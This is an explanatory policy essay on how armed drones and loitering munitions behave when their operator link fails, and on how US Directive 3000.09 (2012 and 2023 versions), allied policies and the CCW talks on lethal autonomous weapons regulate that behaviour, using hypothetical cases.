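# Rules for weapons that lose contact with their operators: US Directive 3000.09, allied policies and the CCW talks

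## What a weapon can do when its link fails, and who sets the rules

Armed drones, loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target) and some missiles depend on a radio or satellite link to their operator. Jamming, hills, distance or equipment failure can weaken or break that link. A weapon whose software can pick out targets may then be able to continue an attack that nobody can stop. The US Department of Defense issued the first policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), whose author worked in the Pentagon office that revised the directive in 2023, cites the war in Ukraine as one reason for the revision, because electronic warfare there could cut off remotely piloted weapons and so made weapons that can work without an operator more valuable.

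### What the link carries

*UAS Contingency Management*, a study by Fern, Rorie and Shively of how air traffic controllers cope with drones that lose contact, describes a drone's link as an uplink, which carries commands from the ground station to the aircraft, and a downlink, which returns data on the aircraft's state. On an armed drone, the downlink also brings the operator pictures from the cameras and other sensors, and the uplink carries the operator's decisions to select a target, approve an attack or abort one.

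The uplink or the downlink can fail without the other, and CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a flight-training reference, counts both cases as a "lost link". If only a weapon's downlink fails, the operator can still send an abort command but can't see when one is needed. If only the uplink fails, the operator may be able to watch the whole attack but not stop it.

Communications can also degrade without failing. Images may arrive late or be too coarse to distinguish an army truck from an ambulance, and commands may get through only after several attempts. The operator still has some control, but less than it appears. If the image is five seconds old, a vehicle moving at 60 km/h is about 80 metres from where the screen shows it. A total loss of contact is obvious to the operator, but the weapon's software can't distinguish, from silence alone, between enemy jamming and an operator who has no orders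 to send. Designers commonly address this by having the ground station send a regular signal and programming the software to treat the link as lost after a set period of silence.

The term link loss covers both degraded and lost communications. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised Directive 3000.09, also groups them in its definition of a "failure", which lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes, along with software errors, spoofing and decoys. Under the same definition, minimizing failures does not mean never engaging targets. Designers must therefore plan for link loss, but the definition does not require weapons to become harmless whenever it happens.

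### What happens after the link fails

Someone programs a weapon's response to link loss before launch. Fern and colleagues modelled three procedures then in use, drawing on interviews with drone pilots and on documents that included a flight manual for the MQ-9, a large American armed drone. The aircraft turns for home one minute after losing contact in one procedure, turns for home after eight minutes in another, and keeps to its planned course in the third. Crews cannot always count on the program. Fern and colleagues mention an RQ-170 stealth drone that the United States lost in the Middle East in 2011 and a Fire Scout drone that strayed into restricted airspace around Washington in 2010.

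Some responses to a lost link don't involve attacking the target. The drone can land or return to base, and once it is near base the crew may be able to reconnect by short-range radio. It can loiter, circling or hovering while it tries to reconnect, for as long as its fuel or battery lasts. It can also disable itself. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from the manual of a small tactical drone, lists a "lockdown" setting that shuts off the motors. A munition could also blow itself up or disable its own fuze.

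A weapon that loses its link can also finish an attack that an operator has already ordered. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition could pursue a selected target after the data connection dropped, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the signal.

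A weapon can also keep selecting targets itself within its mission limits, which a commander sets before launch and which can include duration, area, target types and number of engagements. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as this kind of weapon, reportedly able to find, select and attack targets where jamming prevents radio control. The capability predates the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy could detect and attack enemy radars unaided in the early 1990s, though a radar emits signals that reveal its position, which makes it far easier to recognise than a truck.

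Programmers can chain these responses, so that a drone loiters for three minutes, then flies home, or self-destructs if it lacks the fuel to get there. They also have to choose a default, and makers do not always pick the one that sounds safest. By default, DeltaQuad's drone continues its mission if it loses contact partway through the plan, because the maker expects crews to fly with a "stealth switch" on and communications down. This is fairly harmless for a drone that takes photographs, but on an armed drone "continue the mission" could mean anything from flying the rest of the route to attacking whatever the software finds there.

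A 2026 article published by West Point's Modern War Institute notes that other analysts already want machines to carry encoded boundaries, abort rules and conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or engaging when connectivity is degraded. It adds the question of what evidence a system with an intermittent link should need before it regains a permission it has properly lost. If two seconds of clean signal are enough, an enemy who can fake a signal for that long can restore the permission.

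### Three categories of weapon

The Pentagon sorts weapons by who selects the target. To "select and engage" means to identify a particular target or specific group of targets for attack and then use force against it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which may have no link to the operator after launch. With some of these, crews rely on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

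What a semi-autonomous weapon may attack after losing its link depends on whether the operator had already selected a target. If not, the weapon cannot attack anything and still count as semi-autonomous. If so, it can continue the attack, but the operator can no longer correct it or call it off. Some cases are less clear. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. The operator could settle the question over a working link, but if the link has failed, the drones' response depends on how they were programmed.

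An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Link loss affects how such a weapon works least, because it doesn't need anyone's approval to attack. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that a pilot launches where communications are down. The missile switches on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer vision algorithm and destroys it, and nobody can override it in flight. Horowitz sees no gap in human judgment here, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired, as with today's radar-guided missiles. The comparison is good for a weapon with a short flight but weaker for a drone that searches for an hour, because what the commander knew at launch may no longer be true when the drone attacks.

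Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are autonomous weapons that can select and engage targets unaided but are designed to let an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships, has an automatic mode for attacks too large for a person to handle. Its operators are aboard the ship it defends, so jamming poses little threat to their supervision. If a supervised drone 100 km away loses its link, however, it can still attack, and its operator can no longer stop it.

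Under the 2023 directive, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive's definition of failure lists jamming as a cause. Together, the two definitions suggest that operators should be able to interrupt the weapon even under jamming. For a distant drone, that would require a backup channel the enemy cannot jam. A built-in rule that ends the attack when contact is lost would limit the damage, though strictly speaking no operator would be intervening.

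These labels depend on how a weapon is set up and used as well as on its hardware. Anduril, an American arms maker, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, so crews reportedly use the drones as semi-autonomous weapons even though they could do more. If such a weapon loses its link, a software setting may be all that prevents it from making an attack no one approved. Outsiders can find it hard to tell afterwards which setting was on. A United Nations report of 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but their maker, STM, disputes this.

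### Who writes the rules

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order of the US Department of Defense. It binds only the armed services, the combatant commands and other bodies inside that department, and its terms apply to manufacturers only as far as the department writes them into contracts. It does not cover mines or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Horowitz stresses that it neither prohibits any type of autonomous weapon nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in the text. Its rules on link loss come mainly from two provisions. The 2012 version barred certain semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing contact, and both that version and the current one require a system that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to end it or obtain operator input. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026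 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Allied defence ministries write policies for their own forces, and buying an American weapon does not bring an ally under the American directive. The directive leaves foreign sales to separate approval procedures. The buyer may well receive software built to Pentagon standards, but its own ministry governs how its crews use the weapon. Allies also take part in the international talks as states, and their statements there are separate from the orders they give their troops. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye, a NATO member, told the other delegations in 2026 that it understood the text under discussion to set no new legal standards and not to require constant direct human control.

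Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980. Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. This gives great influence to the states that want the least regulation. Russia, for example, accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide on the forms and methods.

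In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Despite its name, the group is made up of delegations with instructions from their capitals, and it is open to all the parties. From 2024 it worked on a set of elements, a text of possible rules, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. A December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the American definition. On that wording, a weapon that can only finish an attack on a target its operator selected would not be a LAWS.

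The GGE's text is not law. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether that instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result as a recommendation for the CCW's parties to consider and endorse, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Even a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it. By March 2025, only 99 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined Protocol V, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

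### An invented illustration

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. An army sends an armed drone to a 10 km by 10 km area of countryside for 60 minutes. The commander has limited the mission to that area, that time and one type of target, enemy military vehicles. The drone's software can recognise and attack such vehicles without human help. At minute 20, the enemy jams the drone's link to its operator, and the link stays down.

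In Case A, an operator selected a particular vehicle before the link failed. The operator made the decision to attack and has lost only the ability to cancel it. Nobody can call the drone off if a family drives up beside the vehicle at minute 24.

In Case B, nobody had selected a target when the link failed. The drone has 40 minutes of its mission left, and any vehicle it attacks in that time will be one that the software picked and no operator saw.

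In Case C, the drone is still pursuing a target at minute 65, five minutes after its time limit expired. The time limit applies whether an operator or the software selected the target. The drone may also breach the area limit, since a vehicle fleeing at 60 km/h covers 5 km in those five minutes, half the width of the square.

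## The 2012 American ban on selecting new targets after link loss

The 2012 lost-communications clause, a sentence in paragraph 4.c.(1) of the Department of Defense's directive, dealt with Case B, in which a drone loses contact before anyone has selected a target. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". Developers had to design these weapons so that, if communications were "degraded or lost", they could attack only a target or "specific target group" that an "authorized human operator" had already selected.

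The clause was in force for just over ten years. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive in November 2012. The Department of Defense's May 2017 amendments updated references and office titles but did not change the clause. The January 2023 version does not contain it.

### What the clause covered and what it left open

The 2012 directive defined an unmanned platform as any aircraft, vehicle, vessel or spacecraft whose operator is not physically aboard. The clause therefore covered a missile carried by a drone but not the same missile carried by a crewed jet, whose pilot can still choose targets when the radio fails. Loitering munitions are harder to classify because they are both aircraft and warhead, and the directive had no rule on whether a munition can be its own platform. The definition is broad enough to include them, and it would be odd to exempt a drone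 because it carries its explosive inside its body instead of under its wing.

The clause set no threshold for "degraded" communications, so the term covers both a drone with choppy video and one with a failed radio. The missing threshold was less important because a semi-autonomous weapon may not choose its own targets even with a good link.

The clause barred only the combination of selecting a target and attacking it, so a drone out of contact could still search, track vehicles and store their positions for the operator to look at later. It could also finish an attack on a target that an operator had already selected. The clause did not limit how long before the link failed the operator could have made that selection, so a choice made 40 minutes before counted as much as one made ten seconds before. The directive's separate terminate-or-seek-input requirement dealt with engagements that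 ran too long. The clause also did not specify what a drone with no selected target should do instead, so it could fly home, circle or self-destruct.

A semi-autonomous weapon is defined as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. That definition depends on intention, so the clause added a restriction on design. Without it, a developer could have argued that a drone was semi-autonomous because operators would pick every target in normal use, and that letting it choose and attack its own targets under jamming was just an emergency fallback.

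### What counted as a selected target

The 2012 directive let an operator select a single vehicle or a "specific target group", but it did not define that phrase, and how much the clause barred depended on what the phrase meant. If "all enemy tanks in this valley" counted as a group, an operator could select it at launch, and the drone could spend the next hour out of contact, attacking tanks that nobody had seen, without breaching the clause. If a group meant the six tanks on the operator's screen, the drone could attack only those six.

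The 2023 directive supports the narrow reading, since its definition covers a particular formation but not a type of target. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the new directive, Scharre (2023) calls this definition the directive's most significant clarification and says the old phrase caused "considerable confusion". The definition would have made the lost-communications clause much easier to apply, but the same revision removed the clause.

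Fire-and-forget missiles may have no link to lose, and a loss of contact would not affect them because they receive no orders after launch. The 2012 directive classed them as semi-autonomous, even those that lock on only after launch, because the operator selects the targets before firing. The crew's tactics had to "maximize the probability" that the seeker would find only those targets, but did not have to guarantee it.

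Critics have asked whether this makes the category too wide. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre discusses Brimstone, a British missile for destroying vehicles and small boats. In one mode, a pilot fires several Brimstones into a preset area called a "kill box", where the missiles find vehicles by radar and sort out which missile hits which vehicle. In one demonstration, three missiles hit three target vehicles and ignored neutral ones nearby. Scharre replies that Brimstone remains semi-autonomous because it cannot loiter. A pilot who fires it without knowing that there are targets in the box will waste the missile, so a human has still decided to attack that particular cluster. Scharre concedes that the line is thin, because the same seeker and software on a drone that patrols the box would make an autonomous weapon.

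The reply is good for a missile that arrives soon after launch, but weaker for a weapon that Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, described to Scharre. In his example, sensors report a Russian battalion in an area, and US forces fire a missile at it from 150 nautical miles (about 280 km) away. When the missile arrives, it selects a tank, an artillery piece or an infantry fighting vehicle to hit. Work saw no problem with this, since a person had chosen to attack the battalion. But at airliner speed the flight would take nearly 20 minutes, and the operator might in effect have selected little more than an area where enemies had recently been. This supports the critics' case, since a weapon can stay in the semi-autonomous category while its operator knows less and less about what it will hit.

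### Who drafted the clause, and why

Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. According to his book *Army of None*, three classes of weapon got a "green light" for ordinary procurement: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defensive weapons such as the Navy's Aegis system, and non-lethal systems such as radar jammers. Anything more novel got a "yellow light" and needed senior review. The policy was meant to let developers continue existing practice. The lost-communications clause restricted weapons in one of the green-light classes, and Scharre's chapter on the directive gives no reason for it.

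The clause was probably meant to keep humans selecting targets when a more capable enemy cut the link, though this is an inference from the context and the drafters may have had other reasons. The directive listed communications degradation and jamming among the failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and its stated purpose was to make such failures rarer and less harmful. Scharre recalls that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan generally could not jam American drones, but that a major military almost certainly could. Crews of the armed drones then in service selected every target themselves, but Pentagon planning documents of the time were pushing for more autonomy, and one from 2005 anticipated "fully autonomous swarms".

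Scharre also notes that such a rule could mean giving up a valuable advantage when the enemy jams a combat drone. Militaries have to decide what the drone should do in that situation, and few governments have been open about their plans.

### A condition for avoiding senior review

The clause used the words "must be designed", but its position in the directive made it weaker than a flat prohibition. Paragraph 4.c listed the weapons that could go through ordinary procurement. Under paragraph 4.d, any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon outside that list needed approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. A drone that broke the clause fell outside the list, so its developer could still ask those officials to approve it.

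The word "must" in the lost-communications clause probably did not bind semi-autonomous drones that had senior approval. Paragraph 4.d sent some semi-autonomous weapons to senior review. Breaking the clause was apparently the only way for such a weapon to fall outside the list, because paragraph 4.c.(1) otherwise let semi-autonomous weapons apply any kind of force, lethal or non-lethal. If the clause had been an absolute ban, the words "or semi-autonomous" in paragraph 4.d would have had no effect.

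There is no sign that anyone took this route in the directive's early years. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*. Perhaps every armed drone complied with the clause, but it is also possible that nobody checked. Scharre points out that the procurement process had no step requiring developers to ask whether a weapon needed review.

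### What the 2023 directive has instead

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive has no specific rule on what a semi-autonomous weapon may attack after link loss. It lists jamming and degraded communications only as possible causes of "failure".

Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) comes closest to replacing the old clause. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they are "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function as" autonomous weapons. Paragraph 1.2.c requires senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless they qualify for one of the other exemptions, which are mostly for defensive systems. A drone that attacks only targets its operator selects while the link works, but selects its own when jammed, has both modes, so it needs review unless one of those other exemptions applies.

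Another edit supports the idea that these paragraphs replaced the clause. The 2012 guidelines for senior review covered "certain autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems", while the 2023 guidelines cover only autonomous ones. Without the clause, a purely semi-autonomous weapon always qualifies for the exemption, so the review provisions no longer need to mention it.

The new test is wider in some respects. It applies to weapons on crewed aircraft and ships as well as on drones, however their autonomous mode starts, whether through jamming, a timer or a switch. Scharre gives the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems as examples of weapons with several modes, and reads the new wording as requiring review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. A software update that adds such a mode to an older weapon can also trigger a review. The department's procurement rules must now require written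 records that a weapon qualifies for its exemption, one before formal development and one before fielding.

In other respects the test is looser. It depends on how the developer intends the weapon to function, whereas the 2012 clause required a design that would behave in a certain way when communications failed. The 2023 directive also doesn't define "mode of operation", and its flow chart for developers lets a weapon skip review if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". A developer might claim this exemption for a drone whose software can find and attack targets on its own, on the ground that the army plans to leave that function off. Scharre's stricter reading fits the main text better, but a developer could cite the flow chart against it.

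Breaking the 2012 design ban already led to review, so a developer who wants to build a drone that selects new targets when jammed has needed senior approval under both versions of the directive. The versions differ in what a developer must do to avoid review. In 2012, the developer had to design the drone not to attack targets its operator had not selected before contact was lost. Since 2023, the drone must have no intended autonomous mode, and no rule specifically requires the designer to consider what happens when the link fails.

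### How officials and critics described the update

Officials presented the revision as modest. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The department's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), reported that the core of the directive was unchanged. Neither account mentions the lost-communications clause.

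Outside analysts mostly agreed that the update changed little, but disagreed about whether that was welcome. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that it clarified a confusing policy. Some department leaders had treated the old version as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch had called it a moratorium. Kahn replies that the 2012 policy did not restrict development or use. That is slightly overstated, because a drone that broke the lost-communications clause needed senior approval or a waiver to enter formal development.

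Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic compared the two versions closely. They objected that "sufficient confidence" had replaced the stronger word "ensure" and that the department had deleted several references to "control". They also asked a Pentagon official why "shall" had become "will", and learned that it was a matter of house style. But their comparison does not mention that the department had deleted a whole sentence on lost communications. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a legal analysis, emphasizes the change from "human operator" to "operator", but its list of the main changes also omits the deleted sentence.

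Scharre's silence about the deletion is the most surprising, because Scharre led the drafting in 2012. The format may explain it. Scharre annotated the new text paragraph by paragraph, commenting only on the most significant changes, and the deleted sentence was no longer there to annotate. Scharre did link to a side-by-side comparison where readers could have found the deletion.

None of these commentators discussed the missing rule for semi-autonomous drones in 2023, but Breaking Defense did consider how link loss affects autonomous defences. The 2012 exemption for supervised defences covered bases and vehicles with people present. The 2023 version also covers networked defences whose operators are elsewhere. Breaking Defense observed that such a weapon may still fire if the network goes down and no supervisor is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a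 missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

These accounts also give no official explanation for the deletion. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying in a 2023 discussion that every change responded to a question about the original directive. If so, somebody had asked about the clause or the paragraph it was in. The drafters may have thought the clause redundant once they had written the rule on modes. Or they may have wanted to make it easier to field weapons that keep fighting under jamming, since Horowitz has cited electronic warfare in Ukraine as one reason for the revision. The first explanation seems more likely, because a drone that picks new targets when jammed must still go through senior review in most cases, and the deletion therefore did little to make fielding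 it easier.

### Cases A and B under the two versions

In Case A, an operator selected a vehicle before the jamming began, and both versions of the directive let a semi-autonomous drone finish the attack even though the operator can no longer cancel it. But the drone in the illustration can also find and attack vehicles by itself. If its developer has programmed it to do so when jammed, it needs senior review under either version, even if every attack it makes is like Case A, because both exemptions depend on what a weapon would do as well as on what it did on one flight.

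In Case B, nobody had selected a target. The commander had limited the mission to enemy military vehicles, but that is a type of target, which cannot be a specific target group under the 2023 definition. In 2012, a developer could have argued that the commander had selected "the military vehicles in this square" as a group at launch. That argument aside, a drone that spends its last 40 minutes attacking vehicles it chooses itself falls outside both exemptions. With senior approval, it may do so within the mission limits. If a crew switches the function on in the field without approval, its commander is in breach of either version of the directive, because both make combatant commanders responsible for keeping weapons within their exempt uses.

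Real weapons can fall between the two cases. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, describes Ukrainian weapons with "last-mile autonomy", which can carry on if jamming cuts the link in the final kilometre. Such a drone is in Case A if it keeps flying at the vehicle its pilot chose, and in Case B if it picks something from a stored library of permitted targets, even though the pilot may have been watching the area until a few seconds earlier.

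The two versions differ most when the attack is a mistake. Suppose a developer builds the drone to hold its fire when jammed, but a software error makes it treat a list of possible targets as a list of approved ones. In 2012 the developer would arguably have broken the lost-communications clause, which required a design that prevented a jammed drone from attacking unapproved targets. Under the 2023 directive the drone keeps its exemption, because nobody intended it to work autonomously. The error counts as a "failure", and the developer must reduce the risk of such failures to "acceptable levels".

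## The American requirement to stop or obtain operator input

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. This requirement applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, whether or not the weapon needs senior review. It does not mention communications, but it has been the main American rule that can force an out-of-contact weapon to stop since the Pentagon dropped the lost-communications clause in 2023.

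### How the wording changed

The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive set only a time limit. Testing, training and doctrine had to ensure that weapons would "complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that could not do this had to terminate the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing. The May 2017 amendments did not change this wording.

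The Department of Defense's 2023 version adds a "geographic area" and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the 2012 time limit. If a drone on a 60-minute mission follows a truck out of its assigned area at minute 30, it must now break off or get an operator's input. The 2012 wording did not require this because the drone was still within its time limit. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised much of the revision but called the extra limits a positive development.

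Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the new wording bars the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The directive does require bounds, but it sets no maximum duration or area. A commander can let a drone hunt over 10,000 square kilometres for two days, and the drone complies if it stays within those limits. There is a case for this flexibility. According to Just Security, American diplomats in 2016 defended the vagueness of the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. The same could be true of mission limits, since an anti-ship weapon over open ocean can safely search a larger area than a drone over a town.

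The 2023 version also replaced "seek" with "obtain". Read literally, the 2012 wording let a jammed drone request input, receive no answer and carry on. "Obtain" rules out that reading, which would make the requirement useless whenever nobody can reply. An official quoted by the Department of Defense described the whole update as "a clarification". If that is true of the new verb, the drafters had always expected the weapon to wait for an answer. Neither Scharre's annotation nor Human Rights Watch's comparison discusses the change, although it determines whether a jammed weapon that has exceeded its limits may keep attacking.

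Scharre notes that the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" weakened this requirement. The standard is firmer for weapons that go to senior review, because officials must verify before formal development that the design meets it.

### When a weapon has to stop

The requirement does not apply to a weapon that loses contact with its operator but still finishes its attack on time and in the right place.

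Even some officers have believed the rules were stricter than they are. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. Under such a rule, a drone that lost its link before anyone had authorised an attack could not make one. CSIS quotes Pelini in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* and says he was wrong.

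The table shows what the 2023 wording means for an autonomous weapon that already has any approval it needs.

| | Link working | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon can finish the engagement within its mission limits** | It may continue, and an operator may be able to intervene. | It may continue, although nobody can intervene. |
| **Weapon cannot finish within its mission limits** | It must end the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing. | It must end the engagement, because no input can reach it. |

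A drone that breaks off its attack and circles while it tries to reconnect complies with the requirement, because it is not continuing the engagement. If the link returns, an operator can let it resume.

In Case B, the drone lost its link at minute 20, before anyone had selected a target. If it has senior approval to choose its own targets, the requirement lets it attack military vehicles in its square until minute 60. But if it finds a truck at minute 58 and needs three minutes to reach it, it can't finish on time, so on the natural reading it must give up at once. The directive doesn't specify how early the software must detect this, and a less cautious developer might program the drone to chase the truck until minute 60.

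In Case C, the drone should have stopped by minute 60, but it is still pursuing a target at minute 65 with no link. Under the 2012 wording, a developer could have argued that an unanswered request for more time was enough to continue. Since 2023, the drone has needed an answer. If the link had come back at minute 59, an operator could have approved the extra minutes, even though the commander had set the limit. The requirement covers only operator input, so any duty to check with the commander would have to come from other orders.

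A commander can also make link loss a reason to stop. The 2023 wording covers "operational constraints", which could include an order to attack only while an operator is watching. Under that order, the drone in Case B would have to hold its fire from minute 20. The directive does not oblige any commander to give such an order. The 2012 requirement would not have covered one, because it applied only to time limits.

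Partial link loss is harder to handle. If only the uplink has failed, the operator may see that the drone is about to overrun its limits but can't give permission, so the drone must stop. If only the downlink has failed, the operator can send permission but can't see the target. That permission would count as input in the plain sense of the word, but another paragraph of the directive requires controls that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" and give them feedback on the system's status, which an operator with a blank screen doesn't have.

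The commander's intentions may also change while the drone is out of contact. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, says the key issue is ensuring that machines help carry out what commanders and operators intend. If a ceasefire begins at minute 30, the commander no longer intends any attack, but the drone still has the limits it had at launch. A weapon can follow only the intentions someone has given it, so after link loss it in practice operates under the last limits it received.

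### What "terminate the engagement" leaves open

Neither version of the directive defines "engagement" or "terminate". If an engagement is one attack on one target, a drone whose target drives out of the permitted area must break off the attack but can turn around and select another target. If an engagement is the whole mission, the drone must end its mission. The narrower meaning fits better, because the directive refers to weapons completing "engagements" in the plural. Under that meaning, a drone still searching at minute 65 has no engagement to terminate, so the requirement does not make it fly home, although any new attack would exceed the time limit.

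The directive has no rule on what should happen to the weapon afterwards, so it may fly home or self-destruct. A US working paper published by the United Nations (2018) gives the requirement as an example straight after a sentence on "self-destruct, self-deactivation, or self-neutralization mechanisms". This suggests that American officials saw stopping an attack and making a weapon harmless as related. But neither version of the directive names any of those mechanisms, and a weapon can stop attacking while its warhead is still live.

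Leaving the choice to developers makes sense for a large drone that can bring its missiles home, but a small loitering munition may have no safe way to land. If it dives into what looks like an empty field, it could kill someone its camera missed. If it comes down without exploding, civilians may find it, or the enemy may recover and study it. The directive does not apply to unexploded ordnance, so it gives no guidance on a munition that has landed without exploding.

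The requirement also leaves a gap over timing. Suppose the hour runs out during a munition's final dive, one second before it hits the target. The requirement has no exception for the last moments, so the munition should break off if it can, but a sudden turn might send it into a house behind the target. For weapons under senior review, the 2023 directive separately requires officials to verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". A sensible design would keep the munition from starting a dive it can't finish in time.

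### How the directive defines failure

Developers have a separate duty to make weapons robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. A failure is an "actual or perceived" loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed.

Both versions list jamming among the causes of failure, and a jammed weapon can count as having failed even if it can still attack. A drone that can no longer send video has lost an intended function, though its seeker and warhead may work perfectly. Because the definition includes the word "perceived", it also covers cases where an operator sees a frozen picture and believes the drone is out of control when it is flying home as planned.

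The weapon does not automatically have to stop after a failure. A sentence added in 2023 sets the aim of reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not removing all risk by "never engaging targets". The developer of the drone in Case B could add a backup radio to make link loss rarer, or program the drone to hold its fire to make link loss less dangerous. The developer could also let the drone keep attacking if the remaining risk is acceptable, though the definition gives no figure for that.

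Human Rights Watch objects that "never engaging targets" may be the right result for a weapon that lacks meaningful human control or attacks people. That is an argument for a ban, which the directive does not contain. But without the added sentence, a literal reader could conclude that the best missile-defence gun is one that never fires. The sentence rules out that conclusion, but it doesn't prevent a developer from designing a weapon to hold fire whenever the link is down.

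The 2023 directive also changed the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out harm to bystanders and civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. Both versions also include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which weakens the objection. If the drone in Case A kills the family that drives up beside its target, the strike could still be an unintended engagement under the 2023 definition, even though it hit the vehicle the operator selected.

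The 2023 directive also deleted "loss of control" from its guidelines for reviewing weapons, a less noticed change that bears more directly on link loss. The 2012 guidelines required officials to ensure that a weapon's design minimised failures that could lead to unintended engagements "or to loss of control of the system". Elsewhere the 2012 directive specified loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers, but these guidelines did not. One could therefore argue that the design had to minimise the risk of jamming leaving nobody in control, even if the weapon hit only proper targets. The 2023 version measures failure by unintended engagements, so the text no longer supports that argument. The official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that the department had removed "control" from the main policy paragraph for technical accuracy, and because people kept asking how it differed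 from "judgment".

### The "Governable" principle

The 2023 directive also incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. The "Governable" principle requires the department to design AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Scharre notes that before 2023 it was unclear how these principles related to the directive.

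The principle is of limited use after link loss, even though it appears to require an off switch. It concerns unintended behaviour, and a drone programmed to continue its mission under jamming is behaving as intended when it does so. The principle does apply if a software fault makes the drone attack the wrong things, but an operator can't use an off switch without a link, so the drone would need to detect the fault and shut itself down. The wording could cover a device that does this, since it also calls for the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", but it does not state that disengagement must work without communications.

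The principle also covers only AI capabilities, so it might not apply to an older weapon that uses simple fixed rules to find radars by their emissions. The requirement to stop or seek operator input covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they use AI.

### Supervised weapons without a supervisor

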